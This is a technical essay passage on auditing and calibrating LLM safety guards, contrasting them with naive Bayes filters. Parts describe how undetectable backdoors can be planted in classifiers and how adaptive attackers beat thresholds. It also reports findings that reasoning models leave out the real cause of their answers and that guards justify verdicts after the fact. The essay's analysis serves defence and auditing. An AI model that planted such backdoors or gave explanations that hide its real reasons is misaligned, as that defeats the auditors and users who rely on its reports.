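Developers train a conventional classifier on thousands of examples that they have labeled according to a policy, and the classifier has to infer the rule from those labels without receiving the policy itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a guard that instead receives the policy and the content together, writes out its reasoning and then gives a conclusion. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* gives an example in which the policy is the system message (the standing instructions to the model) and the reply ends with VIOLATION or SAFE.

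OpenAI trained its internal version by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts on policy-labelling tasks. The company can now change a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. It concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that the method takes too much computation to run on everything. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select what the reasoning model examines, but safety reasoning has still taken up to 16% of total computation in some launches.

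A probability is harder to get from this design. The verdict depends on the chain of reasoning the model happened to write, so the correct figure is an average over all possible chains:

P(unsafe given message) = the sum, over every chain, of P(chain given message) × P(unsafe given message and chain)

No program can compute that sum, so in practice the program reads the verdict token after one reasoning chain. By then, the guard's probability for a verdict is usually close to 0 or 1. An operator who wants a graded score has to run the guard many times and count the verdicts. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless items, Na found that LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items and a reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Na attributes the gap to the reasoning guard's scores bunching near 0 and 1.

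### A linear probe on another model's activations

The chatbot or agent under protection already turns every message into vectors as it works. A linear probe reuses these internal vectors, called activations, and adds almost nothing of its own:

P(harmful) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the activation at one token, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability, as in logistic regression. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

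The simplest way to score a whole message is to average w · x over its tokens, but a long message can hide a short harmful passage. If a 100-token passage scores +5 per token and the 9,900 harmless tokens around it score −1 each, the average is −0.94 and the message passes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. One of its remedies, using the highest token score instead of the average, handled long prompts better. The paper also recommends training on varied data, because probes remain fragile when real inputs differ from the training examples.

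In Anthropic's production system, a probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. For those exchanges, the final logit is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. An auditor can check this sum by hand but can't check either model's logit that way.

Some researchers offer the probe's intermediate values as an audit record. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) learns a separate "harm direction" for each layer of a model and records how closely a message aligns with it at every layer. This alignment tends to rise steadily with depth for harmful prompts and to stay flat or fluctuate for harmless ones. The rise begins around layer 7 for attempts to trick the model and around layer 19 for social stereotypes. The record is compact, and anyone with the model can recompute it. However, its 32 measurements only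 show how much a message resembles past harmful ones, which doesn't amount to a reason for blocking it.

### One blocked message, two audits

Suppose a school sends "Claim your prize before lunch" to the winners of its raffle. The naive Bayes filter of the previous section gave this message an 87% probability of being spam. Suppose a neural guard gives it 88%, or a log-odds of 2. Both filters block anything above 50%, so both block the message.

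**Replaying the decision.** For naive Bayes, the auditor needs the message, the table of word counts, the prior and the threshold. Adding six numbers gives 1.90 again, on any computer or on paper. A neural guard needs a longer record:

| Design | What a replay needs besides the message, weights and threshold |
|---|---|
| Encoder with a head | The point at which the software cut off the text |
| Verdict token | The full template, the category list and the set of tokens used in the softmax |
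| Reasoning guard | The policy, the reasoning setting, the sampling settings and the saved chain |
| Linear probe | The exact version of the protected model, the layers used and the preceding conversation |

Even with all this, the last digits of a score can change, because computers round after each addition and the order of additions may depend on the chip and on how many messages the server is handling. This can change the verdict only when the score is very close to the threshold. Sampling matters more. When Na re-sampled a reasoning guard's chains and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on 5.08% of inputs. An auditor who replays 100 decisions that way should expect about five to come out differently, even if the log has no errors. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* lists low, medium and high reasoning settings, and a replay at a different setting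 from the original is a different test.

The naive Bayes score is a sum, so it splits exactly into contributions. These are the terms listed in the previous section (+3.40 for "prize", +2.30 for "claim" and so on).

A neural guard has no such list, because the effect of one word depends on the others. Take these invented log-odds for versions of the message with "claim" and "prize" present or deleted:

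| | Without "prize" | With "prize" |
|---|---|---|
| Without "claim" | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| With "claim" | −1.5 | 2.0 |

Deleting "claim" from the full message lowers the score by 2.5, and deleting "prize" lowers it by 3.5, but deleting both lowers it by only 4, not 6. SHAP, a common method, averages each word's effect over every order in which the words could be added. This assigns 1.5 to "claim" and 2.5 to "prize", which add up to the correct total of 4, though dividing it this way is a convention. The division also depends on how words are deleted, since the guard's score may differ if a word is replaced with a gap, a blank marker or another word. LIME, another popular method, fits a small linear model to the guard's scores on many altered copies of the message.

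Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, tested how well these methods pick out the unsafe words in a prompt. On one dataset, LIME's F1 was about 31% and SHAP's 41% to 46%, compared with 77% to 80% for two versions of a guard trained to mark such words. However, a language model labeled the unsafe words used as the reference, so these scores don't directly measure whether an explanation identifies the words behind a guard's verdict. If a guard had blocked the raffle message because of "lunch", a faithful explanation would name "lunch" and score lower for it.

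To find the smallest change that flips a naive Bayes decision, the auditor removes positive terms, largest first, until the total drops below zero. Deleting "prize" brings the total to −1.50, and deleting "claim" alone would also be enough. This procedure always finds the fewest deletions.

With the neural guard, the auditor has to search for word deletions that change the verdict. A five-word message has only 32 subsets of words, so the auditor can easily test them all, but a 50-word message has about a thousand trillion. Trying every deletion of up to three words from the longer message takes 20,875 runs, which is practical for an important case. If one of these deletions changes the verdict, the auditor has a definite finding about the guard. If none does, the auditor has learned only that changing the verdict takes at least four deletions or a different kind of change.

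**Locating the responsible training data.** The ratio for "prize" comes from 89 occurrences in spam and 3 in ordinary mail, and the auditor can retrieve all 92. Suppose 60 of the 89 come from copies of a single scam. Removing those 60, while leaving the counts for other words unchanged, lowers the ratio for "prize" from 30 to 10 and the probability of spam from 87% to 69%. The duplicates made the filter's estimate too high, but it would have blocked the message without them.

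Training a neural guard spreads the effect of each example over all the weights. To measure one example's influence exactly, a developer would have to retrain the guard without it, and LeanGuard's training set has 127,465 examples. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining, but their approximations are poor for large networks. The base model's pretraining text also influences the guard, and the base model's developer may not have published it. The labels may not come from people, either. Larger language models wrote the labels and reasons for the 2.8 million training samples of *YuFeng-XGuard*, and other models checked them, so an auditor who found the responsible example might find only another model's unexplained verdict.

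**Correcting one fault.** The school's message still scores 69% after the operator removes the duplicates, so the operator might also divide the ratio for "prize" by four. That lowers the odds to 0.56 and lets the message through, but it also weakens the evidence against real prize scams. Any filter's correction would have side effects here, because the word occurs in both kinds of mail. In naive Bayes, however, the correction can affect only messages containing "prize", and the operator can rescore the archive and list every message that changes.

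Fine-tuning a neural guard on a few hundred raffle messages changes weights that the guard also uses for every other decision. The operator can rerun a test set, but cannot list the messages outside it whose verdicts have changed. If the guard takes a written policy, the operator can instead add a sentence that exempts prize notices from schools. The operator can read this edit, but cannot tell from it whether the guard will apply the exemption exactly. When *YuFeng-XGuard* tested its guard on rules that widened or narrowed a category, the guard caught 89% of what the new rules forbade, but only 65% of its flags were correct.

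### Did the explanation cause the verdict?

Many neural guards come with explanations, but these may not spare the auditor most of this work. An explanation helps someone find a fault only if it describes what produced the verdict. It may instead be a good argument for the verdict that had no part in producing it, which can still be useful for other purposes.

The guard in *YuFeng-XGuard* emits its verdict as the first token, then generates an explanation conditioned on that verdict. The explanation for a given message therefore cannot have caused the verdict, which makes it hard to accept the abstract's promise that explanations expose the underlying reasoning. Training on explanations may still have improved the guard's judgement in general, as *YuFeng-XGuard* argues, since the same weights produce both. An auditor could test the explanations by replacing the verdict token with its opposite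 and letting the guard continue. If the guard justifies the wrong verdict just as fluently, the fluency of its explanations is not evidence that they reflect its reasoning.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* describes LR-Guard, a guard trained from a larger teacher process that reasons in text. The teacher writes the best harmless reading of a prompt, then the best harmful reading, then a comparison. LR-Guard learns to do this without generating text, using 32 internal slots, 8 for each reading and 16 for the comparison. If someone asks for the reasons, a separate component turns the contents of the slots into text after the decision is made, so this text does not affect the verdict.

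The slots affect the verdict. When the team replaced their contents with those from another prompt with the same label, the guard's confidence in the correct label rose on average. Contents from a prompt with the opposite label generally lowered it. This is a proper causal test of the slots, but not of the text. The training target for the text was the teacher's reasoning, and its quality is measured mainly by how closely it resembles that reasoning (a similarity of 0.83 to 0.89, where 1 is identical in meaning). One annotator checked 100 examples and found that the conclusion of the reconstructed comparison agreed with LR-Guard's own verdict in 85. In the other 15, the reasons given did not support the guard's actual verdict.

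*LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025), also known as ConceptGuard, starts with interpretable features and derives its verdict from them. Aswal and Hudelot trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Of 8,192 features, they kept 134 that seemed to respond to meaningful content. An explicit rule then uses these features to make the decision. The best rule blocks a prompt if at least eight of them fire on the same token.

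Here the explanation did cause the verdict, and an auditor can name the eight features and the token. But all 134 features responded strongly to several categories of harm, and 131 of them responded to "illegal and dangerous activities", so knowing that eight fired does little to explain why the prompt was blocked. With the best settings found in a search, the rule caught 78.8% of harmful prompts and wrongly blocked 21.6% of harmless ones. A guard from Meta with a billion parameters caught only 39.2% of the same harmful prompts but blocked no harmless ones. Blocking about one harmless prompt in five would rule the method out for most services, however accurate its explanations.

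Islam and Surdeanu's guard marks the words that make a prompt unsafe. One head produces the verdict and another marks the words, both using the same encoder, so the marks do not feed into the verdict. To check that the marked words are relevant, the researchers masked the top three and ran the guard again. Its F1 fell from 86.5% to 40.4% on one dataset but only from 87.1% to 77.0% on another, so most verdicts on the second dataset must have rested on more than those three words. The test is also limited because masking "kill" in a question about killing someone makes the question less harmful, and any competent guard would then change its verdict, regardless of the quality of its explanations.

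### Written reasoning that comes before the verdict

A reasoning guard writes its chain of reasoning before its verdict, so the chain could cause the verdict. Na tested whether it does. Training the same billion-parameter model with and without written reasoning gave almost the same average F1, 81.35% and 81.42%. Na then fitted a linear probe to a trained reasoning guard's activations just before the verdict. The probe's confidence in the harmful class was about 0.67 near the start of the chain and about the same at the end. From these results and the 5.08% of verdicts that changed on re-sampling, Na concluded that the guard decides first and justifies the decision afterwards.

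The conclusion is plausible, but each test leaves some doubt. Re-sampling should rarely change the verdict of a guard that reasons well, because sound arguments about the same message should agree. A better test would edit the chain to argue the opposite case and check whether the verdict changed to match. A confidence of 0.67 also falls short of a settled decision. The experiments covered only guards with about 1 and 3 billion parameters, and larger ones may rely more on the reasoning they write.

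Evidence from general-purpose models suggests that a guard's written explanation may omit the real reason for its verdict. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. Among the cases where a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A guard with the same flaw could block a message because of a dialect or a name, then give a plausible explanation about fraud.

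A guard's written reasoning still helps an auditor, mainly by exposing definite errors, such as citing a clause that is not in the policy or misstating the message. The absence of such errors is much weaker evidence that the decision was sound.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

If explanations are this unreliable, one response is to stop explaining opaque models and use readable ones. Rudin (2019) argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

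1. An explanation of a black box cannot match it perfectly. If it did, it would be the same model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and users cannot tell which cases those are.
2. Even a correct explanation may leave out too much. A heat map can show which part of a photograph a network used without showing what it made of that part.
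3. In high-stakes decisions, people must be able to check the inputs and weigh them against facts the model lacks. A black box makes this difficult, and a typing error in someone's record can go unnoticed.
4. Interpretable models are usually about as accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. Many different models tend to fit such data almost equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple.
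5. So nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs as well.

Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. On data from one Florida county, three short rules about age, sex and number of earlier offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS did.

The findings on LR-Guard and on written reasoning support the first premise, which applies to language as much as to court records. But the premise is slightly too strong, because an explanation of a single decision can be exactly true without reproducing the whole model. One example is "The guard would have passed this message without the word 'prize'," which an auditor can confirm by removing the word and running the guard once.

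The premise about accuracy is weak when applied to safety filters. Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables, in which someone has already recorded features such as age and earlier offences in separate columns. She also discusses networks that classify images by comparing them with typical examples, but has no comparable evidence for moderating language. A message has no column for "asks for payment under a false pretext", so some model has to do the grounding by identifying that feature in the text. If that model is neural, the filter still contains a black box at an earlier step. Using plain words as features makes the grounding trivial, but then the filter cannot tell a warning about a scam from the scam.

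Her conclusion allows for this, since it rules out a black box only when an interpretable model performs as well. This puts the burden of proof on the operator, who should have tried a readable filter on the same traffic and measured the difference in performance. That difference may well be small for a narrow task such as catching one known scam, but nothing described so far suggests it would be small for judging any request in any language.

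### Backdoors that no audit can find

The audits above assume an honest developer. Many operators download a guard or buy access to one, and a dishonest supplier could build in a backdoor. This is a secret way of altering an input so that the filter gives the verdict the supplier wants. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some settings no efficient audit can detect such a backdoor.

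One of their theorems covers auditors who can only submit inputs and observe outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, a standard assumption in cryptography, a supplier can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient test will find an input on which the original and modified versions disagree. The modified version contains a hidden signature check, and triggering it without the supplier's secret key would require forging a signature. Anyone with the key can reverse the verdict on almost any input by changing the input slightly. They also show how to make such a backdoor survive further training.

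An auditor who can open the model can find the signature check in this version. Another theorem covers auditors with that access, under narrower assumptions. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer of a network consists of random numbers and training sets only the weights that follow. The dishonest supplier uses genuine data and the correct training procedure, but draws the random numbers from a specially chosen distribution. Telling these from ordinary random numbers would require solving a continuous version of "learning with errors", a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. The backdoor therefore stays hidden even from an auditor who has all the weights and training data. The paper gives a similar result for a simple network with one hidden layer, based on a different hardness assumption.

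All these results depend on unproven hardness assumptions. If the assumptions hold, benchmark testing, a common form of acceptance test, cannot exclude a backdoor when an operator can reach a guard only through the supplier's interface. Even a perfect score is no evidence against one, however many questions the benchmark contains. The theorem about open models does not cover transformers, the type of network in every guard described above, so an inspector might still be able to detect a backdoor in one of these guards. The results also do not show that any guard on the market has a backdoor.

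The operator can learn more by checking how the supplier trained the model. The operator could retrain the guard from known data, using random numbers that the supplier did not choose, or demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed procedure, including the random draws. Either would be very expensive for a large language model. Naive Bayes is easy to check because training is only counting and involves no random choices. The auditor recounts the words and compares the tables. If they match, the supplier has hidden nothing in the weights, and only the training mail could have been tampered with.

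## Turning scores into probabilities and thresholds

An auditor can confirm that a supplier built a naive Bayes table honestly by counting the words again, but the probabilities the filter computes from it may still be wrong. Naive Bayes is usually badly calibrated, and so are most neural guards. Of the messages they score at 0.9, the share that is unsafe may be far from 90%. An operator who treats the scores as probabilities may therefore set a threshold that blocks far more harmless messages than intended.

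### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It compares accuracy with the filter's confidence in its own verdict, so a message with a 0.2 probability of being unsafe counts as a "safe" verdict with a confidence of 0.8. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the standard formula. The evaluator sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence and calculates:

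ECE = the sum, over every bin, of (items in bin / all items) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Here is an invented example with 100 messages, in which the other bins are empty:

| Confidence | Messages | Average confidence | Correct verdicts | Accuracy | Gap | Share of ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 10 | 0.55 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 20 | 0.75 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
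| 0.9 to 1.0 | 70 | 0.97 | 56 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.119 |

The ECE is 0.144. Most of it comes from the top bin, where an operator is least likely to ask for a second opinion.

An overall ECE can hide poor calibration on one class, so *Safety-Flag* also calculates ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model used as a moderator, had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, because it flagged nearly everything with high confidence. A low ECE also doesn't imply good detection. On a test set that is half harmful, a filter that gave every message a probability of 0.5 would have an ECE of zero but couldn't distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones.

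Calibration also depends on the base rate. A filter with a low ECE on a benchmark where half the messages are harmful will overestimate the probability of harm in ordinary traffic, where far fewer are harmful, until the operator adjusts the prior.

### Good ranking with bad probabilities

Suppose two filters rank every message in the same order, but one is calibrated and the other multiplies the first one's log-odds by five. When the first gives a message a 0.8 probability of being unsafe, the second gives it 0.999. For any threshold on one filter, there is a threshold on the other that blocks the same messages. But an operator who sets the second filter's threshold at 0.9, expecting at least nine in ten borderline flags to be right, will block messages whose real chance of being unsafe is as low as 61%.

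Calibration matters when the operator has to keep false positives under a limit. With calibrated scores, the expected number of false positives is the sum of (1 − score) over the flagged messages, so the operator can estimate it without labelling anything. A day with 1,000 flags and an average score of 0.95 should have about 50 false positives. If only 80% of those flags are right, the real number is 200, and the operator can't detect the difference from the scores alone. An operator who trusts only the ranking has to collect messages known to be harmless, find the threshold that flags few enough of them, and repeat this whenever the traffic changes.

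Ranking is also insufficient when some errors are worse than others. Zadrozny and Elkan's *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers* gives the example of a charity that spends $0.68 on each request for a donation. The charity should write to someone only if the probability of a gift times its likely size exceeds $0.68, so the probability threshold varies from person to person. Ranking people by how likely they are to give doesn't determine whom to write to, because a less likely donor may give more. A filter for an agent's commands has the same problem if one command could delete a database and another could at worst create a stray file.

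A model can also have better calibration but worse ranking. *Safety-Flag* measures how many errors remain if a human reviews the half of the items on which a model is least confident. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking, but its error rate fell only from 32% to 25%. Gemma-2-9B had a higher ECE, and its error rate fell from 17% to 8%.

### How naive Bayes becomes overconfident

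The double-counting seen earlier with "wire" and "transfer" gets worse as messages get longer. Suppose a message contains two words that always appear together, each with a likelihood ratio of nine. With even prior odds, the correct probability is 0.90, but naive Bayes gives 81/82, or 0.988. A third such word would raise it to 0.999. Bennett's *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes' Posterior Estimates* presents evidence that the method's probabilities approach 0 or 1 exponentially as documents get longer, because additional words often repeat information from earlier ones.

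Naive Bayes often reaches the right verdict even when it counts the same evidence twice. Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, tested it on 28 datasets, many with clear dependences between features. It was more accurate than a standard decision-tree learner on 19 of them and less accurate on 9. They explain that a verdict can be right even when its probability is badly wrong, because the verdict depends only on which class scores higher. Double-counting usually pushes the probability further toward the class that was already ahead.

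Mixed evidence can remove this protection. If the two-word message gains a third word that is 20 times as common in safe messages, the correct odds are 9 to 20, a probability of 31%, but naive Bayes computes 81 to 20, or 80%, and flags the message. A high threshold can also cause errors. If the operator blocks only messages above 95%, the original message should pass at 90%, but naive Bayes scores it at 98.8% and blocks it.

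Zadrozny and Elkan also describe naive Bayes scores as typically too extreme but good for ranking. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, found that naive Bayes pushed probabilities towards 0 and 1, while the neural networks of the time predicted well-calibrated ones. In that comparison, the human-readable model gave less trustworthy probabilities. Other readable models don't necessarily have this problem. Logistic regression and the conditional random field avoid double-counting by fitting all their weights together.

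### The neural guards of 2024

Neural networks were well calibrated in 2005, but language models trained as guards are not. Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guards on 12 datasets. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for judging prompts, from an open guard called WildGuard, and 11.4% for judging answers, from MD-Judge. On one set of prompts, WildGuard and two versions of Llama Guard gave most of their verdicts with confidence above 90%.

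ECE varies widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another. On answers to adversarial prompts, its ECE ranged from 9% to 37%, depending on which chatbot had written them. An operator who replaces the chatbot may therefore need to recalibrate the guard, even if the guard itself hasn't changed.

On adversarial prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%, which Liu and colleagues treat as a reason to doubt its reliability in real use. An F1 of 92.8% implies that at least 87% of the verdicts were right, so overconfidence in wrong verdicts can account for at most 13 points of the ECE. If both figures cover the same prompts, most of the calibration error must come from correct verdicts given with too little confidence. Such a guard can catch most attacks at a threshold of 0.5 and still miss many of them at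 0.9.

### LLaDA-Guard

A guard published in September 2026 returns to the question behind naive Bayes: which label better explains this text? Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built LLaDA-Guard from a masked diffusion language model, a neural network that learns to restore hidden words using the text on both sides of them. The guard puts the label "unsafe" next to a message, hides 15% of the message's tokens and measures how much probability the model gives to the true ones. It repeats this with the label "safe" and compares the results:

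score = log P(message given "unsafe") − log P(message given "safe")

P(unsafe) = σ(score), assuming equal priors

The score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. To judge a chatbot's answer, the guard keeps the user's question visible and hides only parts of the answer.

Since each pass covers only the hidden tokens, the guard scales the result up to the length of the message. Suppose it hides 3 of 20 tokens, and the true tokens are 1.5, 1.0 and 1.2 times as probable under "unsafe" as under "safe". The logarithms of these ratios add up to 0.59, and multiplying by 20/3 gives a score of 3.9. The guard averages the scores from three random choices of hidden tokens. If the other two scores are 0.5 and 1.6, the final score is 2.0, which corresponds to an 88% probability that the message is unsafe.

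Unlike naive Bayes, the model uses the words around each hidden token. If "wire" is visible, "transfer" may be almost certain under either label, so restoring it adds almost nothing to the score. The guard could undercount the evidence from such a pair, because one word is usually visible when the other is hidden. Training can compensate because it fits the score directly to the labels of 40,000 examples, while also teaching the model to restore text under the correct label.

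Lek and colleagues averaged ECE over seven datasets, and F1 over the six that contain both harmful and harmless items. The seventh contains only harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

| Guard | Average ECE | Average F1 | Harmless but alarming prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.0875 | 84.9% | 87.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.0951 | 78.1% | 94.8% |
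| WildGuard | 0.1091 | 84.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) | 0.1384 | 82.8% | 80.2% |

LLaDA-Guard is clearly better calibrated than Qwen3Guard, a recent guard from Alibaba, but its lead over the older Llama Guard 3 is small. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, Llama Guard 3 did better, with an ECE of 0.071 against LLaDA-Guard's 0.160. These figures can't be compared with those from 2024, because ECE evidently depends heavily on the details of the set-up. For Llama Guard 3 on the XSTest dataset, Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 13.9%, while Lek and colleagues measured 7.7%.

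Another experiment tested whether guards judge the answer or the question. The researchers attached the same safe answer to a safe question and then to an unsafe one. With the unsafe question, LLaDA-Guard flagged the answer 6 percentage points more often, compared with 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. The flag rates of two other guards, which use separate templates for questions and answers, hardly changed, so a likelihood ratio isn't the only way to reduce the question's influence.

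The experiments don't show whether generative scoring is responsible for the good calibration. Lek and colleagues also made the same network predict a verdict token directly, which lowered F1 by about 4 points on average, but they give no ECE for that version. The comparison is also somewhat unfair because they had trained the weights to restore text, not to give verdicts. A clean test would train two copies of the base model on the same examples, one for each method, and compare their calibration.

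Still, the result shows that a filter can use generative scoring without being readable. Naive Bayes and LLaDA-Guard both compute a likelihood ratio, but a person can read only the table of naive Bayes, which typically gives extreme probabilities. The quality of a likelihood ratio depends on the model of text behind it. Under the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Lek and colleagues cite, no other test has higher recall at the same false-positive rate than a threshold on the true likelihood ratio. LLaDA-Guard is meant to approximate that test, but it only estimates the two likelihoods, so the lemma does not guarantee its performance.

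The design lets an auditor see how much each word matters by hiding one word at a time and recalculating the score, much like the deletion tests described earlier. But it requires more computation, since an ordinary verdict takes six reconstructions, while a guard with a verdict token needs a single pass.

### Correcting the scores

An operator can often improve calibration without retraining the filter. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant, T, that makes the known labels of a separate set of messages as probable as possible:

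corrected P(unsafe) = σ(log-odds / T)

A value of T above 1 makes every score less extreme, so no single value can correct double-counting that varies from message to message. For the two-word message, T = 2 correctly reduces the odds from 81 to 9. But for a message with one unduplicated word of ratio nine, it lowers a correct score of 0.90 to 0.75.

In *Safety-Flag*, the best temperatures for six general-purpose models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and scaling reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so once the operator resets the threshold to the same false-positive rate, the filter blocks the same messages as before. *Safety-Flag* fitted each temperature on half of its items and tested it on the other half. Liu and colleagues instead fitted temperatures on one dataset and applied them to the others, and their results were much weaker. Llama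 Guard 3's average ECE on prompts stayed at 16.1%, and MD-Judge's on answers rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

Isotonic regression sorts labelled messages by score and fits the best step function that never decreases, so it doesn't assume that one constant suits every score. Suppose five equal-sized groups, from the lowest scores to the highest, contain 10%, 30%, 20%, 60% and 90% unsafe messages. The second and third groups are out of order, so the method merges them at 25% and leaves the others unchanged. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, warn that isotonic regression tends to overfit small datasets, where a step may reflect only a handful of messages.

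Zadrozny and Elkan used a simpler version for naive Bayes. They sorted about 95,000 training records by score, divided them into ten equal bins, and replaced each score with the proportion of donors in its bin. This significantly improved the probabilities. An auditor can check the resulting ten-row table, and an operator could use the same kind of table to correct a neural guard's scores. But everything in a bin gets the same probability. If the top bin holds 10% of the traffic, no threshold on the corrected scores can flag just 1% of it, so the operator has to keep the original scores as well.

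Both methods need labelled messages, but contextual calibration doesn't. It measures a guard's bias by giving it an input with no content, such as a single space. Liu and colleagues found that the first Llama Guard gave a blank prompt a 75.5% probability of being safe. The correction divides each label's probability by its probability for the blank prompt, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For a message scored as 40% unsafe, the division gives 0.40/0.245 = 1.63 for unsafe and 0.60/0.755 = 0.79 for safe, which rescale to 67% unsafe. As in this example, the correction can change which label is more probable, whereas temperature scaling can't.

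The correction helped most of the guards a little on prompts, but it made WildGuard much worse, raising its average ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard gave the blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe. That is probably reasonable, but the method treats it as bias and multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199, which raises a message's probability of being unsafe from 1% to 67%. This lowered WildGuard's ECE from 4.4% to 0.2% on SimpleSafetyTests, which contains only harmful prompts, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which also includes harmless text.

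### Conformal risk control

An operator who mainly wants to limit errors can leave the probabilities uncorrected and choose the threshold by conformal risk control. Suppose the budget is 1% of harmless messages and the operator has 1,999 harmless messages that played no part in training. The operator picks the lowest threshold that satisfies:

(harmless messages flagged + 1) / (1,999 + 1) ≤ 0.01

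This allows at most 19 flags. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next message as flagged, which is the worst case. The same procedure can limit missed attacks if the operator has a sample of attacks.

In general, the guarantee is that the expected loss at the chosen threshold is at most the limit α. Here, the chance of wrongly flagging the next harmless message is at most 1%. The guarantee holds for any score, whether it comes from a word table or a neural network. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) point out in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* that a related guarantee for choosing between two models doesn't depend on ECE. Bad calibration may change how useful the threshold is, but it doesn't invalidate the limit.

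The 1% is an average over all the samples the operator might have drawn. For almost half of those samples, the true false-positive rate is above 1%, though usually not by much. Uddin and colleagues use a stronger guarantee, that the rate exceeds α with probability at most δ. For a δ of 10%, the operator in the example could allow only 13 flags instead of 19. Very low limits need large samples. Even with no false positives, certifying a rate of 0.05% with the same δ takes about 4,600 harmless messages.

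Some guards return only "block" or "allow", so they have no threshold to adjust. For these, *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) searches for a system prompt that keeps the share of attacks missed below a set limit, with 90% confidence. With one model judging planted instructions, the paper's adaptive search let 78% of harmless items through at a 10% limit and 89% at a 30% limit. Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on fresh test data. However, these limits are loose for a safety filter. A simpler search over 20 fixed prompts could certify no prompt in four of twelve settings.

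### Why an adaptive attacker breaks the guarantee

All these guarantees assume that the calibration messages and the new message are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new message is then as likely as any other to have the lowest score. Messages drawn independently from one unchanging source satisfy this assumption.

A limit that is valid on average for last month's attacks doesn't apply to an attack chosen to beat the threshold. An adaptive attacker tries different wordings and keeps one that the filter scores low, so the new message comes from the part of the distribution that the calibration sample represents least. This is true of both naive Bayes filters and neural guards. The attacker can work out a low-scoring message from a naive Bayes filter's published word table, or find one by trial and error against a neural guard whose weights nobody can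 read.

Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee even if each one resembles the calibration data. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing in 40 attempts would be 87%. Jawad and colleagues tested this by letting an attacker submit many variants of each attack. With a prompt from an ordinary optimiser, the share of attacks that got through reached 80% within 40 attempts. With a prompt certified at 10%, that share stayed at or below 7% even after 100 attempts. The result is encouraging, but the researchers describe it as a diagnostic that the certificate doesn't cover.

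A limit on false positives is more robust against attackers, because harmless users have no reason to seek out messages that the filter will block. It can still fail when harmless traffic changes, such as when a news story brings alarming words into ordinary conversations. After any such change, the operator needs fresh labelled messages and a new threshold. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which applies conformal risk control to agents' tool calls, uses the word "certificate" only when exchangeability holds or after recalibration. If the data have shifted and the thresholds have not been recalibrated, it reports only whether errors stayed within budget.

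## What spam filtering showed

Spam senders have been adapting to statistical filters for more than twenty years, so email is the longest test of readable filters against people trying to beat them. Most early filters were versions of naive Bayes, and users could see and correct the filters' decisions.

### The first Bayesian filters

Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, trained a naive Bayes classifier on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 that arrived later. Besides words, the classifier could use about 35 hand-picked phrases, such as "be over 21", and about 20 other features, including the sender's domain type and the time of day. Because losing legitimate mail is much worse than receiving junk, the filter blocked a message only if the probability of junk was above 99.9%.

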